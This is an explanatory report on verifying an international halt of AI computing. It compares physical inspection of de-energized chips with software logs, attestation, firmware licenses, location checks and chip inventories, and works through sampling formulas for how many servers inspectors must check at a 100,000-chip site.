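# Verifying that AI computing has been shut down: physical inspection compared with software controls

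## What a claim that AI computing has stopped has to show

In a compute halt, a stated set of AI chips does no computation, or none of a stated kind, for a stated time. The operator is the company or state that runs the chips and claims to have halted them, and the verifier is the outside party that checks the claim. The verifier does not take the operator's word, and it has reason to doubt the operator's software too, since whoever runs a computer can usually decide what it reports about itself. That leaves physical evidence from the chips, the cables that power them and the machinery that cools them. The practical question is whether this evidence can support a claim that the chips have stopped, and when an inspection of existing hardware is enough for the verifier to certify the halt.

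### From the grid to the chip

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the large parallel calculations that AI models need. Researchers often use NVIDIA's H100 as a reference chip. It performs up to 989 trillion arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Eight H100s typically share a server, which also holds ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. Servers are mounted in racks, and a data center is a building full of racks, plus the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running.

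The same chips can be used for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs a long calculation over large amounts of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In inference, the finished model answers requests and its parameters stay fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) states that training a large model uses thousands of chips linked by fast connections, while dozens to low hundreds of connected chips are enough for efficient inference. An agreement may impose a partial halt by forbidding one kind of work and allowing the other.

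Both kinds of work depend on a chain of electrical equipment. Power arrives at high voltage from the grid or from on-site generators. Transformers lower the voltage, switchgear routes the power to the halls, and batteries bridge short interruptions until backup generators start. Cables carry the power to the racks, where power supplies convert it to the low-voltage direct current that the chips use. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, which fans, pumped liquid and chillers must remove from the building. A break in the electrical chain stops all the chips downstream unless another path feeds them, and data centers are designed with spare paths.

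As an example, a declared data center with 100,000 H100-class chips in 12,500 servers would draw about 100 MW at full load, or one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the server, network and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same ratio, equating 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s. It puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so the example site would hold about 0.5% of those chips. The paper also says that satellites reliably detect data centers drawing more than 10 MW, a tenth of this site's draw.

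### Who has proposed a verified halt

Much of the detailed work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards catastrophe as the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 research agenda from MIRI's governance team, proposes an "Off Switch", the team's name for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to restrict dangerous AI development across borders. The team favors building that infrastructure and then using it for an internationally coordinated halt on frontier AI.

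In November 2025 the same team published a treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would sit on an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring. Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The example site is far above that threshold and close to the top of the range in 2025, when the team counted data centers with more than 100,000 H100s among the very largest.

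The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations a training run may use, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The parties would ban training new models above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. A developer could train a new model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only after reporting the plan and getting approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training below 10²² FLOP would face no oversight. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. The numbers are the authors' best guesses, and they expect negotiators to revise them.

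Article VII by default allows chips in the declared facilities to keep running under monitoring. The technical body can use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, controls on the chips, declarations of what the operator ran, and reruns of declared work. Under paragraph 3, if these measures give too little assurance, the hardware "must be powered off, and its non-operation continually verified", either by inspectors on site or by another method the technical body has approved.

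Article II defines twenty terms but not "powered off", so it is unclear whether a server in standby would comply. It defines AI hardware broadly, including power supplies, networking equipment and cooling equipment as well as chips. Read literally, an order under paragraph 3 would require all of this equipment to be powered off, which would give an inspector more to check. Each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so as written, the text could let the United States or China block an order against its own sites.

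Paragraph 3 might apply widely with present technology, although it looks like a fallback. Scher and colleagues think that chip owners could probably bypass remote monitoring on current hardware, and that until better tools mature, chips must be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. A year later, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, similarly concluded in the blog survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down.

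Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors. They treat complete shutdown as the last resort. They say it stays reliable even where monitoring leaves doubt, because every chip is in a controlled facility and the operator can cut its power from a single point. They argue that this is feasible but did not test it at a real site, and a single cutoff point is doubtful in a building with many backup power supplies.

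In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a different approach, which they called a "hardwired pause". It would stop training for perhaps ten years by ending the production of chips that can train new models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training, as co-author Wesley Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The plan also calls for phasing out the older chips, and somebody would have to check that they were gone.

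The main objection to any such halt is that governments afraid of falling behind will not agree to stop, or will not keep to an agreement. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by proponents of the hardwired pause, says that a pause might be feasible but still not last because the United States and China fear each other. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would act, because superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone, and they offer a staged version that begins with less demanding steps.

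That reply works only if leaders come to share the authors' estimate of the risk. By November 2026, as Nautilus reported, both governments had still declined to slow AI through regulation, and the developers that paused their own training that year did so voluntarily. Verification cannot make a government willing to stop, but it can remove one reason for refusing, because a government that would stop alongside its rival will still refuse if it expects the rival to cheat undetected.

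### Four states an operator might claim

An operator who says that a site has "stopped" could mean any of four things, and they call for different evidence.

The least demanding claim is that the chips are running but doing only permitted work, such as answering users after all training has stopped. A single prohibited job would disprove this, but finding one requires knowing what the chips are computing. The verifier might rerun a sample of declared work and get a different result, find chip-hours that no declared job accounts for, or measure more traffic between servers than inference needs. Walking through the building helps less, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues expect that data center inspections could expose unauthorized training only if the chips kept some form of activity log (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024).

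A power meter does not show how much computation a chip is doing either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy a chip spends on each operation depends on the number format, the values it multiplies and the supply voltage. The operator chooses all of these. A chip doing a few operations that each use a lot of energy can therefore draw the same power as one doing many operations that each use little.

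The operator may instead claim that the chips are idle, meaning powered on but doing no work. Any computation would refute this, and power use above the idle level, extra heat or network traffic would be signs of it. This claim is somewhat easier to verify than a partial halt. In the analysis by Kimpson and colleagues, part of the hidden work that a meter cannot exclude grows with the amount of declared work, because legitimate computation can hide other computation. That part disappears when no work is declared, but the uncertainty about overhead remains. Idle chips still draw electricity, the amount varies with clock and sleep settings that the operator controls, and a small enough job can fit within that variation. Idle chips can also resume work almost at once.

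De-energized chips are physically cut off from every source of electricity. To check this, a verifier doesn't need to know what the chips are computing. Voltage at a server's input or current in a cable that feeds it disproves the claim, whatever the software reports, and the verifier can test for both with its own instruments. Scher and Thiergart call this measure an "emergency chip shutdown", in which the operator unplugs the data center from its primary and backup supplies. They regard the logic as trivial, since chips without enough power to operate cannot be training anything. They also think a verifier could probably confirm the shutdown from outside, using the site's power draw and knowledge of its generators, perhaps with thermal imaging. The difficulty is showing that every source is disconnected, since a single live path to one rack makes the claim false.

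Finally, the operator may have dismantled the servers or removed the chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of AI chips stacked on a table instead of sitting in racks with the cooling and network connections they need. The claim is false if a chip is still installed and connected. A missing chip is a worse problem because it may be running in another building, in which case the operator's statement that it has gone is true but doesn't show that it has stopped computing. Under Article V of the draft agreement, broken and surplus chips count as working until the technical body has certified their destruction, so an operator could not explain a gap in the count by saying that the missing hardware had failed.

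The verifier needs to know less about software as the halt moves from permitted work to removal. The restart time, or how long the operator needs to return the chips to useful work, generally gets longer, and the halt costs the operator more. Scher and colleagues faced this trade-off when they decided to let existing chips be kept. A country that quit the agreement could resume training quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if it first had to rebuild its chips and the industry that makes them. They answer that strong verification and a will to enforce would be enough, and they doubt that a longer warning is worth the loss of all AI chips. Servers that are switched off but intact have the same weakness, because a verifier who correctly finds a site off today may have little time to react if it restarts tomorrow.

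### Which chips, in what state, for how long

A certificate for the example site might state that the 100,000 chips on the attached list of serial numbers were de-energized from noon on March 1 to noon on March 31. This specifies a set of chips, a state and a period, and an error in any one of them can make the certificate worthless even if the other two are correct.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak rate, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limits set in the draft. At the same rate per chip, the whole example site would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and one percent of it (1,000 chips in 125 servers) would take about 12 days. These figures assume that the work spreads over the chips without loss, which is optimistic for a large cluster. Even so, if a month-long certificate were correct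 for only 99 percent of the chips, the rest could complete two prohibited training runs in that month.

| Chips left running at the example site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (all) | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 (10 percent) | 28 hours |
| 1,000 (1 percent) | 12 days |
| 100 (0.1 percent) | 117 days |

How much this matters depends on the violation that the halt should prevent. The concern behind the hardwired pause is models significantly beyond the present frontier, and Mint estimates that training one would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A thousand overlooked chips would be negligible by that standard, but they would breach the draft agreement within two weeks. The verifier therefore has to know the limit before deciding how many servers to check and how long a gap between checks to allow.

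An inspection shows the state of a machine only at the time of the inspection, but a certificate for a month also has to cover the time between inspections. Seals, cameras and inspectors who stay on site provide that coverage. This is presumably why paragraph 3 of Article VII calls for continual verification.

A certificate covers only the chips on its list, so even a flawless certificate for the example site would not rule out an undeclared second site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at finding undeclared hardware, because the facilities a verifier must find get smaller as the computation needed for a violation falls.

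### The operator and the verifier

How good the evidence has to be depends on who might be cheating. Scher and Thiergart consider the most capable state actors, who have physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks. They want verification to increase the time or resources needed for a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. They add that weaker measures can still be useful in combination. A company under domestic regulation would usually have fewer means, so a check that works against a state should also work against the company.

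The operator in this threat model controls all the software on the site. This includes the operating systems, the programs that assign jobs to chips, the firmware (the low-level code built into the hardware), the monitoring dashboards, and the building-management system that records pump and breaker activity. Logs from any of these therefore count only as the operator's own claims. Kimpson and colleagues similarly assume that the operator controls the workload, the clocks and the idle states. Their verifier trusts only an off-chip sensor, which is physically separate from the monitored chips, such as a meter on the power feed. They leave out utilization counters and on-chip clocks because the operator controls the chips that produce these readings, and the tamper-resistant readouts that might make them trustworthy do not yet exist.

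Unlike someone monitoring remotely, inspectors verifying a halt can enter the site, count servers, open racks, follow cables and attach their own instruments. They cannot inspect all of the operator's code, and they have no reason to assume that the site drawings are complete or that the staff escorting them are candid. Their task is to detect secret violations. If the operator expels them and switches the machines back on, the violation is obvious and the problem becomes enforcement.

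An operator facing such a verifier will probably still offer software evidence first, since the logs already exist and handing them over costs little.

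## What software and on-chip controls can prove about a halt

The job log is the easiest evidence for an operator to hand over. A data center's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, logs which chips each job used and for how long. Cloud companies bill their customers from these records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI chips by how close they are to use, and lists these records among those deployable now. Ansari considers their main limit to be that each cloud company records only its own customers' work, which leaves out machines that a developer runs for itself.

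A verifier can test a log of declared work by rerunning a sample of it, but if the log lists no jobs during a halt, there is nothing to rerun. The log would look the same whether the chips had stopped, the jobs had bypassed the scheduler or somebody had removed the entries.

An H100 also has built-in counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power. These measure computation more directly than a log does, because they also register jobs that never went through the scheduler. In principle, a verifier could read them at the start and end of a halt and look for any change. However, NVIDIA built the counters for debugging, and engineers read them through firmware that the operator controls. Ansari compares three designs for metering a chip's work, considers adapted counters the cheapest and the weakest against an adversary, and suggests using them for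 domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

Each server typically also has a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets staff switch the server on and off remotely. It reports whether the server is on, and a verifier with access could query all 12,500 controllers at the example site far faster than an inspector could walk the aisles. But the operator administers the controllers and can change their firmware, so the reports could be false. The controllers also run on standby power, so one that reports "off" is still receiving electricity through the server, and even an accurate report does not show that the chips are de-energized.

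### Why an operator's reports cannot certify themselves

A report is evidence of a halt only if the verifier would be less likely to receive it when the chips are running. In terms of probability:

odds of a halt after the report = odds before × P(report | chips halted) ÷ P(report | chips running)

An honest operator whose chips have stopped will almost certainly hand over an empty log, and so will a cheating operator who can edit the log. If the verifier thought a real halt was four times as likely as a fake one before reading the log, it should therefore still think so afterwards. If only one cheating operator in a hundred could produce a false empty log, the odds of a real halt would rise from 4 to 1 to 400 to 1.

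More reports from the operator's machines add little, because an operator who can alter the log can usually make the counters and controllers agree with it. A program that checks the logging software also runs on those machines, so it needs checking too. Verification has to rest on something outside the operator's control, such as a key it cannot read or a measurement it did not make.

Logs are still worth collecting. A log that shows a training job during a halt is believable, since the operator has no reason to fake evidence of its own violation. A false log makes detailed claims that an employee's account or power-meter readings can contradict. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well for many kinds of claim. A company with hundreds of staff would have trouble keeping a fabricated log secret, though a state that can punish people for talking would find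 it easier.

### Statements signed by the chip

Attestation is meant to let a verifier get reports from a chip without having to trust its operator. NVIDIA fuses secret keys onto each H100 during manufacturing. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. A verifier can then send the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a report on its identity and firmware, signed together with that number. The verifier can tell from the number that the reply is new, and from the signature that nobody, including the operator who relays it, has altered it.

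A trusted execution environment goes further by isolating a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. Combined with attestation, it could let an operator prove that a chip ran an approved program without revealing the model, which a power meter cannot do. Ansari notes that the environments on current GPUs did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, so they could not be used for frontier training. Intel's documentation for its attestation service lists multi-GPU attestation for the H100 and the newer B200, so part of the gap may have closed. But checking the identity and firmware of several chips is still much less than verifying everything a large cluster computes.

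All this depends on the signing key staying secret. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could use another device to produce signatures that appear to come from that chip. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, because nobody appears to have tested them rigorously enough. Ansari cites an analysis by RAND, a policy research organization, which found that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. Cloud companies use those features mainly to protect customers who share hardware, but in a halt the suspected party has physical possession of the chip.

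Even with stronger keys, a chip without power cannot sign anything. The verifier should therefore expect no signed report from a halted chip, but would also receive none if the operator had disconnected the chip from the network and kept it computing. An idle chip that still has power can sign a report, but the report describes only one moment. To cover a month, the chip would need a protected meter that counts every operation and that the operator cannot reset. Two signed readings could then show that nothing ran between them. Ansari lists such meters among the mechanisms that still require research and development.

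### Licenses and restricted firmware

A chip with an operating license requirement works only while it holds a license signed by a regulator, which covers a fixed period or amount of computation. The regulator orders a halt by not renewing the license. Scher and Thiergart add that the chip would not need an internet connection, since somebody could bring the license on a physical drive.

Licensing has an advantage over attestation for verifying a halt. The secret it relies on is the regulator's signing key, which never has to enter the operator's building, and the regulator knows which licenses it has issued. But the regulator does not know whether the chip enforces them. Enforcement depends on nobody having modified the code or circuit that checks the license, and, if the license has an expiry date, on the chip's clock. Scher and Thiergart think firmware could add licenses to current chips,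 but call the result "very unlikely to be secure against state actors" unless cameras or other tamper-evident measures support it.

An expired license may also only slow a chip rather than stop it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU without a valid license falls back to 1 percent of its performance. At the example site, that would equal 1,000 chips at full speed, enough to pass the draft agreement's training limit in about 12 days. The scheme would severely penalize a business that rents out chips, but it would not halt computing.

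A design by James Petrie, a researcher on secure AI hardware, would build the license check into new chips. Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each control some essential logic and stop it when the block's allowance ran out. Defeating one block would leave the rest in place. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1 percent of a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks so small would have room for the protections that smartcards and payment terminals need against physical attack.

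Restricted firmware would let a chip run only approved functions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a rule against training across more than 16 GPUs, which would suit a partial halt that stops training but leaves inference running. They think a list of approved programs would be more practical than a list of forbidden operations. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to block backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust a model's parameters in training, because it is mathematically similar to operations that inference needs.

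The operator can also refuse to install firmware on existing chips, or go back to an older version if the chip permits it. The H100 appears to have some protection against such rollbacks, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is strong enough. Expiring licenses would help, because a regulator could refuse to renew them until the operator had installed the update, but this works only on chips that already check licenses. Somebody has to confirm the first installation on every chip, which probably requires a site visit for hardware built before the agreement.

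### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate security processor between the AI chip and the outside world and seals both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone breaks in. Depending on the design, the processor could count operations, record parts of the AI chip's memory, control which other chips the AI chip communicates with and enforce licenses. Regulators could update the rules after the hardware was made.

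Of the software-side proposals, FlexHEG comes closest to proving a halt. A security processor that accounted for all of a chip's operations could support a negative claim, such as that the chip did no training in March. The claim would hold only if the enclosure was intact, the keys were secret and the accounting was complete. Ansari also points out that nobody has published an answer to how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through the security processor.

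Retrofitting might be quicker than making new AI chips, because the second processor can be simpler and slower than the chip it guards. For a version that attests to location, Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for development and another year for production and installation. Retrofitting requires temporary physical access to every chip or server. An inspector who can reach all 12,500 servers at the example site to enclose them can also disconnect them, so the enclosure adds little to an immediate halt. It would be more useful later if the parties wanted to let the chips work again under restrictions.

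Both sides also have to trust the security processor, which is difficult when each suspects the other of hiding a flaw in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey from the same year that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Once the hardware is in use, no one can patch the hidden flaws the survey covers.

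Their own proposal does not need a chip that both sides trust. Devices on every network link between a data center and the outside world would record cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic, and optical splitters would let the operator check what the verifier receives. The team expects that a small group of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

A network tap does not rely on the AI chips' own reports. At a halted site, it should record no results leaving the building, and results from an undeclared job would be evidence of a violation. But a tap alone would not detect a computation whose results stayed inside, and it depends on somebody watching the building to make sure all traffic goes through it.

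### How close these mechanisms are to use

Scher and Thiergart's estimates date from November 2024 and cover design and implementation. The two assume a political effort comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. Ansari's ratings, from April 2026, describe the most advanced version reported in the literature.

| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart: time needed from November 2024 | Ansari: status in April 2026 |
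|---|---|---|
| Records of chip use | under 1 year | deployable now |
| Location checks by signal delay | 2–4 years | near-term |
| Trusted execution environments | 1–4 years | research needed for treaty-grade use |
| Licenses in firmware on current chips | 1–3 years | research needed for hardware-enforced licenses |
| Firmware limited to approved functions | 2–5 years | not rated separately |
| FlexHEG | 2–5 years | research needed |
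| Counting chips in inspections | under 1 year | inspection deployable now |
| Unplugging a data center | under 1 year | not rated |

By the end of 2026, the shortest of these estimates for licenses, trusted execution and FlexHEG had passed. They assumed a political effort that never began, so this does not refute them. Ansari's ratings suggest that the mechanisms a treaty would most need were still the least mature, but they rest largely on the same earlier literature and so don't independently confirm slow progress. Ansari repeats an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. If serious work had started in 2026, wide coverage would have arrived between about 2031 and 2034. A halt before then would mostly involve chips without these controls.

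The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues also relies on inspectors first. Tamper-resistant controls could later allow more use of the chips with fewer inspections.

### Location checks in 2026

Location checking is the most commercially advanced on-chip mechanism. It works because no signal travels faster than light. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. A reply that arrives within one millisecond cannot have come from more than 150 km away, since light covers 300 km in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area where the chip could be.

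NVIDIA's version is part of a monitoring product called Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA introduced it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An open-source program on each server reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The product supports the H100's generation, but its cryptographic attestation covers only the next two generations, so the verifier at the example site would not get signed reports from this tool.

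On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the product at "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. It gave no starting date. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly the number at the example site. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That can help detect a chip smuggled to another country, but not one moved to a warehouse across town. According to Wccftech, the product also has no "kill switch", so it cannot enforce a halt.

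By December 2026, American lawmakers were close to requiring some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reported that month, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". The term covers software, firmware and hardware, but also periodic on-site audits, so the law could take effect without any new feature on the chips. The act would also require reports of suspected tampering.

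The industry has given conflicting accounts of how hard this would be. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account. NVIDIA's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more plausible, although tracking chips for cooperative customers is much easier than tracking them when a state is resisting.

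Even a perfect location check would be poorly suited to verifying a halt, because a chip needs power and a connection to respond. Every successful check therefore proves that the chip still has power. Once the operator cuts the power, the checks fail, and the verifier can no longer use them to confirm that the chip is still in its rack. Location checks could help establish where the chips were the day before a halt, but the verifier needs another way to track them after it begins.

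### What changes when an inspector is present

Software controls could let one office check signed reports from thousands of sites every hour, while Ansari describes inspections as labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Software can also distinguish a permitted program from a prohibited one, which a voltmeter cannot do. New chips could be much harder to tamper with than the H100, because their designers could plan for an owner who wants to cheat.

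Physical checks, though, avoid the software controls' most important weaknesses when the claim is that chips are de-energized. An inspector who tests for voltage at a server's input does not need a secret key, honest firmware or any reply from the chip. The inspector can also see whether an unresponsive machine is switched off or missing from its rack.

Ansari argues that on-chip controls do not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Somebody still has to check for those traces, so this standard reduces how often inspections are needed but does not replace them. Ansari also argues that even a state could not afford to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and that a flaw planted during manufacture is the greater danger. The cost argument is more reassuring if a violation takes hundreds of thousands of chips than under the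 draft agreement, where 1,000 would be enough.

Physical checks share some weaknesses with software. An operator can refuse to admit an inspector just as it can refuse an update, although either refusal would be a warning. A voltage test covers only the time of the test. The verifier can leave a meter behind to cover the following weeks, but, much like an AI chip with attestation, the meter sits in the operator's building and sends signed readings that depend on a secret key. Unlike the chip, the meter is built by the verifier, who can keep it simple and seal it. Both methods also miss any chip the verifier does not know about.

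## Accounting for the chips, on declared sites and elsewhere

An inspector can test only the machines the verifier knows about. Suppose the operator of the example site bought 101,000 chips, installed 100,000 and sent the other 1,000 to a building it never declared. Inspectors could find every server on the site de-energized and sign an accurate certificate, while the 1,000 chips in the other building exceeded the draft agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The verifier therefore needs a list of chips before checking any of them, and evidence that the list is complete.

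Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin by declaring the data centers in their countries that hold AI chips, counting the chips and keeping a registry of their owners and locations. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. The registry might take less than a year to set up. Filling it would be harder, because millions of chips were already in use in 2024 and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

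### The declared inventory

For the example site, the declaration would list 12,500 servers, the rack that holds each one, and the serial numbers of the eight chips inside each server. The operator writes this list, so the verifier has to compare it with records that other companies keep. AI chips usually pass from a chip company such as NVIDIA or Huawei to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, and then to the buyer. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from both kinds of company and looking for buyers who have not declared what they bought. Domestic authorities would get the full records, while international inspectors might see only samples. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

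The number of chips delivered to an operator, minus those it can show it sold, moved or destroyed, should equal the number on its sites. A one percent discrepancy at the example site would be 1,000 chips. Some discrepancies will have innocent causes, such as an unrecorded resale. An honest operator can usually resolve these by producing the chips or the paperwork, so the verifier should worry most about those that remain unexplained.

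Factory records are more useful for chips that do not exist yet. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip before anyone sells it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests then checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. It calls existing chips "a challenge", though perhaps many could be traced retroactively. Shavit was less hopeful in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), writing that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that governments might be unable even to locate many of them.

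An inspector needs an identifier to match a chip with its registry entry. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring a unique one on every AI chip and comparing it with the declared inventory. Many chips already carry a serial number. Shavit describes how the manufacturer burns it in and an inspector can read it physically or electronically. A match shows that this is the chip the inspector asked for and that the owner has not secretly sold it.

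A serial number is good evidence only if nobody can copy it or move it to another device. A printed label can be copied or moved, and a number the chip reports electronically passes through firmware that the operator controls. The H100's secret signing key would be a better identifier, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is safe from the most capable states. Existing chips therefore lack an identifier that a verifier could rely on against such a state.

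A shutdown makes chips harder to identify, because a chip without power can't report its identification number or sign anything. An inspector would have to open the server and read the markings on the chip. It would make sense to take the inventory just before the halt, while the chips can still respond. The verifier could collect a signed reply from every chip, record which server it should be in, and seal the server once the power is off. Inspectors would still have to open some of the servers and count the chips, because a chip in another building could send a signed reply over the network.

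### What arms control offers as a precedent

Governments have already accepted inspections that count hardware. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors confirmed the number of warheads on deployed missiles, counted the nuclear weapons on bombers and checked that weapon systems had gone out of service. Wasil and colleagues consider this a suggestive precedent for data centers, because the treaty allowed a limited number of highly structured visits to count specific items. An earlier treaty, START I, also allowed continuous monitoring at some facilities. Shavit notes that Russia let Americans inspect its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. A halt that applied to both countries' data centers could offer a similar exchange.

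*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies this experience to chips. Inspectors would pick a random sample of chips by their identifiers, and the operator would have to give them access to those chips. Visits should often come at random times and on short notice, so the operator has less chance to cover anything up. The paper also suggests giving inspectors broad authority to interview people and a way to collect tips.

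The comparison is weaker for the objects themselves. Missiles and bombers are large, and there are few enough to list one by one. The example site alone has 100,000 chips, each small enough to carry. Scher and Thiergart warn that a lost or stolen chip would be hard to find because it looks like any other computer hardware from a distance. Missiles also belong to armed forces with no reason to sell them, whereas AI chips belong to companies that routinely buy, rent out and resell them.

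Hiding one missile puts a country only one missile over its limit, but a country that hides one percent of its chips can use them for an entire prohibited training run if it waits long enough. Inspectors certifying a halt also have to check that each machine is off, whereas missile inspectors only have to count.

### How many servers an inspector has to check

The most thorough approach is to check every server. If each check took five minutes, the 12,500 servers at the example site would take about 1,040 hours, or six and a half days for 20 inspectors working eight hours a day. A random sample is much quicker, and a simple formula gives the required size.

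Let *N* be the number of servers on the site, *D* the number in violation (for example, because they still have power) and *n* the number the inspector checks. Let *b* be the verifier's maximum acceptable chance of missing all the violations.

Any one server in violation escapes the sample with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*, which is the same as 1 − *n*/*N*. If it has escaped, *N* − 1 other servers remain, of which *N* − *n* − 1 are outside the sample. Another server in violation therefore escapes with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is slightly smaller. Continuing in this way for all *D* servers gives:

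P(all escape) = (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *D* + 1)/(*N* − *D* + 1)

No factor in this product is larger than 1 − *n*/*N*, so the whole product is at most (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Setting that expression equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*D*))

In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann apply the same relation to stocks of nuclear material. Their *D* is the number of items that would have to be defective for a given mass of material to be missing. They describe their methods as consistent with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

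The formula is an approximation that errs toward larger samples. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation gave samples the same size as the IAEA's version or up to three items smaller. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, warns that approximations used in nuclear audits can also give samples that are too small. This formula cannot do so if the inspector rounds up, because it never understates the chance that a sample will miss every discrepancy.

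If 125 servers at the example site are in violation and the verifier accepts a 5 percent chance of missing them all, *n* = 12,500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/125)), or about 296. The exact calculation gives 295. If only 10 servers are in violation, the inspector has to check about 3,236, more than a quarter of the site. The table gives the sample for several sizes of violation and how long the chips in those servers would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the rate Scher and colleagues assume.

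| Servers in violation | Chips in them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Servers to check (5% chance of missing all) | Servers to check (1% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 28 hours | 30 | 46 |
| 125 | 1,000 | 12 days | 296 | 452 |
| 10 | 80 | 146 days | 3,236 | 4,613 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 years | 11,875 | 12,375 |

A few hours of spot checks can rule out a large violation, but ruling out a small one requires checking nearly every server. To be 95 percent sure of finding a single live server, an inspector has to check 95 percent of the servers on the site.

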